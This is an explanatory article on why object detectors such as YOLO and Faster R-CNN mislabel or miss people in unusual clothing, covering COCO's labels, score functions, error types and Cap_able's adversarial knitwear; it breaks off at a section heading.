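# Why Object Detectors Mislabel or Miss People Who Look Unusual

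## How a detector names objects from a fixed list

An object detector is a program that finds objects in a picture. For each object it returns a box, a label and a confidence score, which is a number between 0 and 1. Carmakers use detectors to find pedestrians, schools use them to look for guns, and broadcasters use them to keep a camera on the ball. The labels are usually right, but a detector may label a person "giraffe" if they are wearing a jumper knitted with certain patterns.

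A detector can only return labels from a list fixed before training, or return nothing. This detector's list included "giraffe" but not "jumper". Some people look unlike those in the training pictures for ordinary reasons, such as a costume or a bicycle at their side, and the detector can mislabel them as giraffes. Adversarial patterns, which researchers compute to make a particular detector fail, can cause the same error. But these patterns exploit the weights of a particular network, while an odd coat is merely rare in the training data, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

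### Where the list and the boxes come from

Many detectors learn from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a large collection of labeled everyday photographs. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) describe how they drew up 272 candidate categories, partly by asking children aged four to eight to name every object they saw, and then voted to narrow the list to 91. They wanted photographs of cluttered scenes, so they searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone tends to return a large dog in the middle of the frame.

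Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled the photographs in COCO. Eight workers looked at each photograph and dragged an icon onto one example of every category they found. Eight workers then marked the individual objects with crosses, a single worker traced the outline of each one, and three to five others judged the outline. Software computes the tightest box around each outline, although people often say that detectors learn from boxes drawn by humans. Workers assigned all the object names.

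Lin and colleagues released 80 of the 91 categories. The eleven they left out include hat, shoe and eyeglasses, which appeared too often to outline. A detector trained on COCO can therefore label a zebra or a frisbee but not a hat. People make up nearly 270,000 of the 886,000 outlined objects in the 2014 training and validation pictures, but that count doesn't show how many of them were in costume.

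The labels also contain mistakes. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) reports sloppy outlines, unlabelled objects and wrong names, and a re-annotation in *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) added more than 200,000 small objects. Leaving a person unlabelled does some harm in training, because the usual schemes count any unlabelled region as background.

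During training, the detector processes a picture, a formula called the loss measures how far its boxes and scores are from the human annotations, and an optimiser slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. After many passes, the weights reflect whatever patterns helped to separate people from zebras, buses and empty pavement in those photographs. The training distribution is the range of images and labels in the data, together with how often each kind occurs. Many users don't train a detector themselves but download a pretrained one, with COCO's list of object names, and apply it to their own pictures.

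### From picture to boxes

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that most detectors of one common type share. A network called the backbone first turns the pixels into features, which are grids of numbers that vary with the shapes and textures in the image. The detector then proposes candidate boxes, far more than it will need. For a 640 by 480 pixel image, Faster R-CNN, a classic two-stage detector, keeps the 1,000 candidates that a first network scored as most likely to contain an object. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, skips that selection and processes all 163,206 boxes of a dense grid.

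For each candidate box, one component adjusts the edges to fit the object better and another computes a raw score for every label. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), a popular one-stage detector, outputs 85 numbers per candidate box: four for its position and size, one for "objectness" (whether it holds any object), and one for each of the 80 COCO labels.

The detector converts the raw scores into confidence scores and discards every box that falls below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression sorts the boxes of each label by confidence and deletes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a typical limit is 0.5. Since the procedure runs separately for each label, a "person" box doesn't delete a "zebra"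 box on the same body. Some newer detectors don't need this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to return one box per object, but the standard version still takes its labels from a fixed list.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual choice of threshold as the value that gives the best mean average precision (mAP) on test pictures of the familiar kind. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) explains how to compute mAP. The calculation ranks all boxes with a given label by confidence, then tracks precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far) down the ranking. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for that label, and mAP is the mean over all labels. The threshold with the best mAP may work poorly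 for people in costumes, because they contribute almost nothing to the score.

### Two ways to turn raw scores into confidences

Suppose a candidate box holds a person in a black-and-white striped coat. The raw scores are 2 for person, 4 for zebra, 1 for giraffe and 0 for background (none of the labels). Raw scores can be negative or greater than 1, so the detector has to convert them to values between 0 and 1.

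Softmax makes the entries share a total of 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides by the sum:

confidence of label k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

The four powers are 7.4, 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 65.7. Zebra gets 54.6 / 65.7, or about 0.83, and person gets 0.11.

A sigmoid handles each label without regard to the others:

confidence of label k = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_k))

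It needs no background entry, because low scores for every label already indicate background. The table shows both results for the striped coat, first with the original raw scores and then with 5 subtracted from each, as might happen if the picture contained much weaker evidence for everything.

| | Raw score | Softmax | Sigmoid | Raw score minus 5 | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
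| Person | 2 | 0.11 | 0.88 | −3 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Zebra | 4 | 0.83 | 0.98 | −1 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Giraffe | 1 | 0.04 | 0.73 | −4 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Background | 0 | 0.02 | none | −5 | 0.02 | none |

Softmax gives zebra 0.83 in both cases because it depends only on the differences between raw scores, and subtracting 5 from every score doesn't change those differences. With sigmoids, person and zebra both come out high in the first case, and giraffe also exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the detector can report all three labels for one body. Some software keeps only the top label for each box and would return only "zebra". In the second case, no sigmoid output exceeds 0.27, so with a threshold of 0.3 the detector reports nothing. Redmon and Farhadi chose sigmoids because labels can overlap (a woman is also a person), whereas using softmax assumes that each box has exactly one correct label.

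A detector sometimes gives an unlisted object a listed name, but it doesn't have to, despite the common claim that it must always pick something from its list. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, wrote that a network among unfamiliar objects is "forced to choose a class label" from those it was trained on. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, likewise write that a detector still boxes an unlisted object and gives it a listed name. However, the right-hand half of the table shows a sigmoid detector reporting nothing. A softmax detector can also report nothing, because background competes with the other entries. Raising the background score from 0 to 7 lowers zebra to 0.05. The claim fits an image classifier that has no background entry and no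 threshold, which is probably where it comes from.

Reporting nothing is also common in practice. Montoya and colleagues looked at Faster R-CNN on a standard benchmark whose test pictures are meant to contain none of the listed categories. The detector produced no box above the threshold for between 27% and 59% of the pictures, depending on the training data and the test set. These results show that a detector does not always name something from its list, but they are little help in estimating how often it overlooks a listed object, because an empty result is presumably correct for most of those pictures.

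Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector SSD and the original DETR, which was the first well-known detector built on a transformer, use softmax with a background entry. Separate sigmoids are now more common. RetinaNet, YOLOv3 and most of YOLOv3's successors use them, as do later transformer detectors such as Deformable DETR and RT-DETR. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the YOLO family, lists binary cross-entropy, the training loss that goes with sigmoids, for YOLOv10. YOLO11, on which Jocher and colleagues built their model, also uses sigmoids.

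### Misses, wrong labels and false detections

A detector can make three kinds of mistakes about a person. In a miss, the person is there but the detector reports nothing. In a wrong label, the detector draws a box that fits the person but names another category. In a false detection, it reports an object that isn't there, such as a gun where a student holds a clarinet.

Bolya and colleagues define wrong labels, false detections and misses so that a program can count them. A wrong label is a box that has an overlap of at least 0.5 with an object of another category. A false detection, or "background error", is a box that overlaps no annotated object by more than 0.1. A miss is an annotated object with no corresponding box, not even a misplaced or mislabeled one. They also define error types for badly placed and duplicate boxes. One picture can contain several of these errors alongside correct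 detections. The student with the clarinet may get a correct "person" box as well as the mistaken "gun" box.

In 2022, Miller and colleagues traced the failures of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, and found that the detectors had usually located the object but failed to name it. With a threshold of 0.3, and counting wrong labels as failures, Faster R-CNN failed to detect 28.8% of the objects in COCO's validation pictures and RetinaNet 32.7%. The component that scores the labels caused 77.5% of these failures in Faster R-CNN and 94% in RetinaNet. In the largest group, about 58% of all failures in Faster R-CNN and 78% in RetinaNet, a candidate box already covered the object, but the detector scored it as background.

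### Two senses of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data. The term covers two situations. In the first, the object's category is not on the detector's list. Lee and colleagues show a giraffe that a detector labelled "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. The detector had no giraffe category, so the best result would have been no box at all. In the second, the category is on the list but the example looks unfamiliar, as with a person in a costume. The correct label is "person", and an empty result is an error.

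A filter that rejects unfamiliar-looking boxes, or marks them "unknown", works well for the giraffe, but for the person in the costume it may replace a wrong label with a miss, or even discard a correct label. Much of the research on out-of-distribution detection concerns categories missing from the list, so its success rates don't show how well a method would handle unusual-looking people.

Miller and colleagues have some evidence on the second situation from household objects. They ran detectors trained on COCO on 2,400 pictures of books, bottles and cups that someone had rotated in front of a robot. All three categories are on COCO's list. The failure rate was 37.5% for Faster R-CNN and 48.5% for RetinaNet, well above the COCO figures. The share of failures due to confusion with another listed category was 44 percentage points higher than on COCO for Faster R-CNN and 55 points higher for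 RetinaNet, which made it the most frequent cause. The researchers infer that the training pictures lacked those viewpoints. Rotating an object is different from dressing a person unusually, but the result suggests that an unfamiliar look can lead to a wrong label at least as readily as to a miss.

### Why an unfamiliar picture can get a high confidence

Confidence often falls when the input is strange, but nothing guarantees this in the usual kind of network. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved something close to the opposite in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

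Their theorem concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, the gaps between the raw scores grow in proportion to the factor. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the leading label's confidence approaches 1. The striped coat shows the effect on a small scale. Doubling its four raw scores raises the confidence for zebra from 0.83 to 0.98, and tripling them raises it to 0.997. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two labels have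 identical linear parts in the region. With sigmoids, by the same reasoning, each confidence typically approaches either 1 or 0, so the detector may output a label with near certainty or output nothing.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so can't be scaled up indefinitely. Their experiments provide some evidence that networks can be overconfident on images too. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, had an average top confidence of 0.95 on new pictures of the same kinds. The average was 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on noise, which is still fairly high for pictures that contain nothing from the ten categories. The researchers also scaled up noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the valid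 range. The network's confidence still exceeded 95% on nearly all of them.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, including sketches and blurred images. The outputs tended to move towards a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each label in the training data, which is normally a cautious answer. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker features in the later layers, so that the network's fixed constants dominate the result.

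The two findings are compatible because one is a proof about inputs arbitrarily far away and the other is a measurement on real images and texts. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats them as separate regimes, one where the output keeps growing along a straight line and one where it settles to a constant. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a partial remedy by proving that adding an extra class of a special form rules out arbitrarily high confidence. A detector's ordinary background entry does not guarantee this, because its raw score, like those of the other entries, is linear in the outer regions.

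Kang and colleagues found two exceptions to their rule, which are perhaps more useful here than the rule itself. Adversarial images of digits pushed the outputs further from the cautious constant than normal digits did, which is one reason to treat computed patterns separately from rare appearances. The second exception was a network that estimated age from faces. When the researchers added speckled noise, the outputs moved away from the constant and the estimated ages went up. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

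None of these networks was a detector, so applying their results to detectors is conjecture. Most candidate boxes in training cover background, so a drift towards the training frequencies should end in a miss. This might well happen to a person whose clothes resemble nothing on the list. A striped coat is more like the speckled face. It is unusual on a person, but it supplies strong features of exactly the kind that raise the zebra score, so there is no reason to expect the confidence to fall.

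## Which wrong label a detector chooses: sharks called aeroplanes

Much of the best evidence on how a detector chooses a wrong label comes from pictures of animals and household objects. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected thousands of photographs that a COCO-trained detector got confidently wrong, then tested which features of the pictures caused the errors. "Adversarial" in the title means only that the pictures fool detectors. They are unaltered photographs, so they show rare appearances rather than adversarial patterns.

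### How the researchers collected the mistakes

They ran EfficientDet-D7, one of the most accurate detectors of its time, on OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million photographs with boxes for 600 categories. They kept a picture if the detector, with a confidence above 0.8, either gave an annotated object the wrong label or drew a box that matched no annotated object. They ignored missed objects, which are common in crowded scenes. This left 43,860 pictures, roughly 2% of the collection.

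Some of these apparent errors were gaps in the annotations, because OpenImages doesn't label every object. Five people therefore checked each picture and decided by majority vote whether the detector was really wrong. They also rejected objects that were blurred, partly hidden, badly framed by the box, or only drawn or printed on a billboard. Only 7,934 pictures passed. Other annotators then drew boxes around every object in those pictures that belongs to one of COCO's 80 categories. They boxed 9,943 objects, including 3,551 people.

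The detector labelled a shark "aeroplane", a moth "umbrella", a tiger "zebra", a skull "donut", a coin "clock" and a rhinoceros "elephant". The objects in each pair look alike in some respect. A shark's fin resembles the tail of a plane, and coins and clocks are both round, with characters near the rim. COCO has no label for any of the six mislabelled objects, so these count as false detections, even though the detector found a real object. The researchers also found wrong labels on objects that COCO does have labels for, such as a car labelled "motorcycle".

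### How far the scores fell

The table gives mAP for five of the seven detectors that Lau and colleagues tested. In the last column, a box on an unlisted object no longer counts as an error.

| Detector | COCO validation | Natural Adversarial Objects | Same, ignoring unlisted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
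| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |

EfficientDet-D7's score fell by about three quarters, from 53.4 to 13.6, but the researchers had picked the pictures because that detector failed on them. The drop is therefore a poor estimate of how it would do on unfamiliar pictures in general. The smaller EfficientDet-D4, which is less accurate on COCO, did better here. Faster R-CNN was not used to select the pictures, and its score fell by 36%. ImageNet-A, an earlier collection for image classifiers, is an extreme case of the same effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, explain that its makers deleted every picture that a network called ResNet-50 got right. ResNet-50 therefore scores 0% on it, while a closely related network scores 6%.

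Faster R-CNN's last figure is slightly higher than its COCO score, which suggests that its entire drop in score came from labelling unlisted objects as listed ones. The comparison is rough because these pictures average 1.3 listed objects and COCO's average 7.4, so these pictures may be easier in other ways. EfficientDet-D7 recovers only half its COCO score, so it must also have done badly on listed objects.

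### Newer detectors

Detectors have improved a great deal on COCO since 2021, but they still make this kind of error. In *From COCO to COCO-FP*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the errors of a detector called Co-DETR to find 3,772 pictures that contain no listed object. They added these to COCO's 5,000 validation pictures and tested 26 detectors with fixed label lists, including YOLOv10 and the transformer RT-DETR. The detectors often labelled koalas, sea lions and dugongs "bear". Average precision at an overlap of 0.5 fell by 2.8 to 7.8 points for every detector. These drops are small compared with those in the table, partly because more than half of the pictures were ordinary COCO ones. Co-DETR lost 5.0 points, less than many detectors that weren't used to choose the pictures, so the selection effect isn't always as strong as it was for EfficientDet-D7.

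If resemblance drives the errors, detectors should label unlisted objects more often when they look like listed ones. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* with two sets of 1,000 pictures. One showed unlisted objects similar to the training categories, and the other showed very different objects or plain backgrounds. A perfect detector would return no boxes for either set. YOLOv10, trained on the 20 categories of the older PASCAL VOC dataset, returned 946 boxes for the similar objects and 440 for the other set. Faster R-CNN returned 2,150 and 1,335, and RT-DETR returned 2,311 and 1,589. The plain backgrounds must account for some of the difference. The difference was much smaller for a YOLOv10 trained on driving scenes, which returned 701 and 666.

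### Texture and small parts

A shark has a fin like an aeroplane's tail, but their overall shapes are not much alike. To test how much overall shape matters, Lau and colleagues swapped three random pairs of patches inside each box that EfficientDet-D7 had drawn, which left the outline barely recognisable. They then ran the detector again, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. For most categories the detector's confidence changed only modestly, and in one example it still labelled the scrambled shark an "aeroplane".

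The researchers conclude that detectors are overly sensitive to local texture. But a patch that contains a whole fin still contains it after the swap, so the test can't separate the effect of skin texture from that of small, recognisable parts. The test better supports the broader claim that the detector needs little more than local detail to choose a label. For people in unusual clothes, that detail could be a texture, such as a knitted pattern, or a part, such as the wings of a costume.

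The idea of texture bias comes from research on image classifiers. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes the original experiment, which used pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and later work in which classifiers associated polka dots with shower curtains. However, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that convolutional networks (CNNs) have no such bias, and cites evidence that transformers rely on texture less than older networks do. It also cites a finding that neither a texture bias nor a shape bias reliably predicts how well a classifier handles new kinds of pictures. The patch test did use a detector rather than a classifier, but it was a convolutional one from 2020.

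### Whether the background misleads a detector

Lau and colleagues found little sign that the background corrects a wrong label, even though a shark is usually under water and an aeroplane isn't. They used Mask R-CNN, a detector that also traces outlines, to cut out the object detected with the highest confidence in each picture and place it on six new backgrounds, including a forest, a road and an underwater scene. The confidence hardly changed. They also estimated how much each pixel in 1,000 pictures contributed to the label score. For most categories, more than half of the contribution came from inside the box.

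Classifiers depend more on the surroundings than detectors do, probably because their training doesn't indicate where the object is. Li and colleagues show a stingray that a classifier labelled "volcano" with 0.88 confidence, largely because of the background. When they built one classifier into a Faster R-CNN, which locates objects before labelling them, its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 7% to 22%.

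Surroundings can also mislead detectors. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. Depending on the elephant's position, a Faster R-CNN detected it, missed it, or labelled it "chair". The detector also missed a cup elsewhere in the room that it had previously detected, and relabelled a chair as a couch. In 29 pictures edited this way, the pasted object substantially altered the detections of the original objects at 21% of positions. At positions where it covered none of them, the figure was 4.5%. Pasting leaves unnatural edges, which may cause some of these effects.

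In another of their pictures, YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blanking everything outside the box didn't change the label. When the researchers also blanked the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, it became "dog". A rectangular box always includes some background pixels, so a measurement that assigns most of the influence to the inside of the box doesn't rule out the background's influence.

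*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026), the most thorough test so far, tested five detectors, including versions of YOLO26 and RF-DETR, a recent transformer. The researchers moved single objects from COCO photographs onto natural backgrounds, some typical for the object and some not. Misses rose by between 90% and 227%, depending on the detector. False positives (wrong labels and false detections together) fell by between 33% and 61%, partly because the researchers had chosen backgrounds with nothing in them to detect.

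These results and those of Lau and colleagues seem to conflict because the two groups measured different things. Lau and colleagues compared a box's confidence before and after the background changed, which requires a box in both pictures. Zlotnikov and colleagues also counted the objects that no longer had a candidate box at any confidence. On the least typical backgrounds, the share of objects with a candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. An odd setting therefore seems more likely to make a detector miss an object than change its label.

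The researchers found a similar pattern in unaltered COCO photographs, so pasting can't fully explain it. They sorted objects into five groups by how strongly each was associated with its scene. Detectors missed between 29% and 66% more objects in the least typical scenes than in the middle group. They also missed 8% to 23% more in the most typical scenes, which is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that detectors learn only a narrow range of ways an object can look in its usual place.

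Backgrounds can also produce a label by themselves. Wu and colleagues found that many of YOLOv10's false "bird" detections came from green foliage, presumably because birds in the training pictures often sat in trees. Models that answer questions about pictures make similar errors. *DASH* (2025) reports that one of these, PaliGemma, wrongly reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in photographs of empty mountainsides.

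### Three ways the training data shapes the error

People often blame such mistakes on "biased" training data. "Biased" can refer to at least three things: which labels exist, which pictures the dataset's makers collected for each label, and how often each label occurs.

A detector's training labels determine which wrong labels it can give. EfficientDet-D7 labelled a tiger "zebra" because COCO has a label for zebras but not for tigers. PASCAL VOC has a label for horses but not for zebras, and *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (Sarkar, Chudasama and colleagues, 2024) shows a VOC-trained detector labelling a zebra "horse". Driving datasets may have no label for horses. When Wu and colleagues ran a detector trained on one such dataset on about 1,000 pictures of horses, it reported more than 1,000 pedestrians.

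The list of categories also affects what information a network keeps. Lee and colleagues measured how well the features at each stage of a VOC-trained Faster R-CNN separate listed objects from unlisted ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last stage of the backbone scored 93, but the two layers just before the label scores reached only 60 and 65. Those layers are trained to tell the 20 listed categories apart, so training does not push them to keep the features that distinguish an unlisted animal, such as a giraffe, from a listed one, such as a horse.

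The second factor is the choice of pictures. COCO has no "fish" label, so its makers had little reason to collect underwater photographs, and its detectors learned about birds and aeroplanes without seeing many sharks as background. Lau and colleagues used a separate network to turn each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, then plotted these on a flat map where similar pictures lie close together. Several areas where COCO has few pictures contained many of the detector's mistakes. One had fish labelled "bird", another insects labelled "umbrella", and a third vans labelled "truck". This association doesn't prove that the shortage of pictures caused the mistakes, especially as pictures of things COCO has no label for would tend to lie in such areas anyway.

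Such gaps also exist within a listed category. Wu and colleagues found that software for spotting unlisted objects often rated birds with rare shapes or colours as very foreign, sometimes more so than most of the unlisted objects. Like these birds, a person in an elaborate costume is an unusual-looking member of a listed category.

### How much evidence it takes to turn a person into a zebra

The third factor, the frequency of each label, is easier to calculate with. People are by far the most common objects in COCO. According to *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), they appear in 64,115 of the training pictures, which is more than half. A detector should therefore need strong evidence before it prefers a rare label to "person". Bayes' rule gives the amount:

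P(person | appearance) / P(zebra | appearance) = [P(person) / P(zebra)] × [P(appearance | person) / P(appearance | zebra)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which depend only on how common the labels are. The second is the strength of the evidence, or how much more often this appearance occurs among people than among zebras.

Lau and colleagues count 36,781 objects in COCO's validation set, including 11,004 people, 1,932 cars and 1,791 chairs. That leaves 22,054 objects for the other 77 labels, or about 286 each. If we use this average to estimate the number of zebras, the prior odds are 11,004 to 286, or about 38 to 1 in favour of "person". A detector that followed the rule would choose "zebra" only if the appearance were more than 38 times as common among zebras as among people. If there were half as many zebras, this minimum ratio would double.

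Suppose that the detector uses only one feature, bold black-and-white stripes, and that 90% of zebras show it clearly. The rest depends on how many people in the training pictures wear such stripes:

- If 5% of them do, the stripes are 18 times as common among zebras. This isn't enough to overcome the prior, and "person" wins with a probability of 0.68.
- If 0.5% do, the ratio is 180, and "zebra" wins with 0.82.
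- If 0.05% do, the ratio is 1,800, and "zebra" wins with 0.98.

These probabilities leave out all other labels. The rarer the garment is among the people in the training pictures, the higher the probability the detector gives to the wrong label. The shortage of pictures of people in stripes is therefore a much better explanation of why a detector labels people as zebras than the imbalance between labels. The imbalance can't explain the mistake, because "person" is a frequent label, which makes every other label less likely.

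The person's outline can reverse this result. Suppose an upright, two-legged outline is 100 times as common among people as among zebras, and that outline and stripes are independent for each label, so their ratios can be multiplied. In the middle case above, the odds change from 4.7 to 1 for "zebra" to 21 to 1 for "person". A detector that made full use of the outline would rarely label a person in a striped coat "zebra". But the patch test suggests that detectors rely heavily on local detail, so they may give the outline much less weight than this calculation does.

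The same arithmetic applies to softmax scores. If training worked perfectly, the difference between two raw scores would equal the natural logarithm of the odds between the two labels. The prior of 38 to 1 would then add about 3.6 points in favour of "person". In the earlier example of the striped coat, "zebra" led by 2 points, so the evidence from the image would have to favour "zebra" by about 5.6 points. For that, the stripes would have to be about 280 times as common among zebras as among people.

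Real detectors only approximate this calculation. They learn from candidate boxes rather than whole objects, so a large person may supply many examples and a tiny one very few, and most boxes contain background. Some training losses, such as RetinaNet's, are designed to reduce the influence of easy examples, which weakens the link between a label's frequency and its score. Detectors with sigmoids score "person" and "zebra" separately instead of comparing them.

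The prior can also be wrong for the place where someone uses the detector. On a shopping street the odds against a zebra are far greater than 38 to 1, but a detector pretrained on COCO still reflects how often each class appears in COCO. For a very unusual garment, the training pictures may show nobody wearing it. The detector then cannot learn from them how often people look like that, and its score depends on how the network extrapolates from the clothes in those pictures.

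## Knitwear that a detector labels as giraffes and zebras

The most widely reported case of software labelling a person "giraffe" involves the Manifesto Collection, a line of brightly coloured knitwear from the Italian company Cap_able. Its founder, Rachele Didero, had the idea in 2019 while studying fashion in New York. In Politecnico di Milano's *The inventor of the sweaters that block facial recognition*, she recalls a conversation about Brooklyn tenants who had fought their landlord over face-recognition cameras. A friend who was a computer engineer told her about images that trick recognition software. Didero developed the idea in a master's thesis at the Politecnico and later started the company with Federica Busani.

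The collection uses adversarial patterns, so it is weak evidence about clothes that are merely unusual. Cap_able's patent, *Method for Manufacturing a Knitted Fabric Reproducing an Adversarial Image* (2024), covers only the knitting. The method starts with an image that already fools detectors and turns each pixel into a stitch. The patent gives no detection rates.

### What the company reports

*CAPABLE* (Didero and Conti, 2022) describes the makers' own tests with YOLO. Models wore the garments indoors and outdoors, standing still and moving. Depending on the pattern, YOLO detected nothing, people, or animals such as dogs, zebras and giraffes, with confidence for the animals ranging from 30% to 99%. The models' faces stayed outside YOLO's boxes, unlike those of models in other clothes, and the researchers counted this as success.

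The company usually mentions just two outcomes, no detection and an animal label. In *Cap_able blocks facial recognition software with knitted clothing*, it told Dezeen that YOLO doesn't recognise wearers as people but finds the animals "within the fabric".

Cap_able's success rates are hard to interpret because its founders describe them differently each time. Didero put the rate at about 60% in The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*, where success meant that YOLO identified, for example, a giraffe but not a human face. She told CNN that the clothes work 60% to 90% of the time, according to Gotkine's *Fed up with facial recognition cameras monitoring your every move*. Busani said in Business Insider's *A $400 sweater tricks facial-recognition cameras into thinking you're a zebra* that YOLO identified at least 60% of the wearers as animals instead of humans.

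The 60% success rate could be a share of wearers or a share of video frames. If the company tested ten people and succeeded with six, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If 60% is the share of frames, the chance of detecting a wearer at least once is much higher than 40%, because a camera records many frames of each passer-by. If frames were independent, the detector would miss the wearer in all of ten frames only 0.6% of the time, or 35% of the time if the success rate per frame were 90%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real chances of escaping detection would be higher, but a wearer who needs to stay undetected for several seconds still needs a very high success rate per frame.

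### Three explanations of the animal label

A "giraffe" label could have three causes. The detector may have found a picture of a giraffe in the cloth, which is arguably correct, since a human might also say there is a giraffe on the jumper. It may have boxed the wearer's whole body and mislabelled it. Or it may have missed the person and reported only the picture. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

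| Explanation | Position of the "giraffe" box | "Person" box | Same jumper on a hanger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture in the cloth | On the picture | Still there | "Giraffe" |
| Changed label | Around the whole body | None, or a lower score on the same box | Probably nothing |
| Missed person | On the picture | None | "Giraffe" |

Most of the evidence suggests that the detector draws a box around part of the cloth, rather than changing the label on the wearer's box. Cap_able, the company behind the knitwear, also says the animals are in the cloth. Gotkine reports that it made some of its patterns by starting with an image of an animal and adjusting it with an algorithm. According to TrendWatching, another garment makes the software report a crowd of tiny people on a single sweater. A changed label can't explain that, because one body has only one full-sized box to relabel.

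In Didero and Conti's account of the successful trials, the position of the faces also suggests that YOLO missed the wearers rather than mislabeling them. An ordinary "person" box includes the head, and a body-sized box with a changed label normally would too. If no box contained the face, YOLO probably hadn't reported the person at all.

Press reports often say instead that the software labels the wearer as an animal. New Atlas writes that the patterns make the software treat the wearer's entire body as an animal, and Gotkine describes a yellow frame around a man whom the software identifies as a giraffe. Didero has given both versions. In the Politecnico interview, she says that the software may assign the wearer to a category such as "animal", and the same article mentions animals within the fabric. The explanation may also differ between patterns.

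The size of the box affects how a researcher would count the error. The patent recommends a pattern less than 50 cm wide. Suppose YOLO draws a 50 cm square box labelled "giraffe" on a person whose own box would measure 60 by 175 cm. The overlap is 0.25 / 1.05, or about 0.24, too small to count as a wrong label under Bolya and colleagues' definition. They would count a missed person and a separate error for the giraffe box. If the camera shows only the upper half of the body, the overlap rises to 0.48, just short of the 0.5 needed for a wrong label. A slightly closer view could pass that threshold, so the same jumper could produce different kinds of error depending on how close the camera is.

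### Why "giraffe" doesn't rule out "person"

A detector can label the wearer as an animal and still detect a person. Most YOLO versions score each class separately with a sigmoid, so "zebra" and "person" can both exceed the threshold, as they did for the striped coat. If the software displays only the top label, a viewer might wrongly conclude that the detector missed the person.

A picture on the chest interferes even less with detecting the person, because the picture and the body have separate candidate boxes, and a "giraffe" box doesn't normally suppress a "person" box. If the detector misses the person, something else has to have lowered the person's score.

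YOLO scores thousands of candidate boxes, and finding a giraffe in one doesn't use up a limited supply of attention, so Didero's statement to The Record that her images keep "all the attention from the algorithm" is misleading. But the pattern can affect the features of nearby boxes. Rosenfeld and colleagues, for example, made a detector miss a cup by pasting an elephant elsewhere in an image of a room. A computed pattern could lower the "person" score in a similar way, whether or not it also looks like an animal.

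Cap_able could settle the question by publishing every candidate box, with its scores for both "person" and "giraffe", before any filtering. It would need to test the same people wearing the collection and wearing plain jumpers of the same cut. Testing a jumper with an ordinary picture of a giraffe would show whether the computed pattern adds anything. Readers would also need the YOLO version, the confidence threshold, the number of trials, and the distance and lighting for each trial.

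No such data seem to be public. Didero and Conti write that the lighting and the lustre of the yarn affected the results, but they don't give the YOLO version, the number of trials or the distances. The company probably used a version pretrained on COCO, since dog, zebra, giraffe and elephant are all on COCO's list of labels. So is "orange", the label that YOLO gives to a Cap_able T-shirt from 2025 with a confidence of up to 75%, according to Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right*.

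### Finding a person and recognising a face

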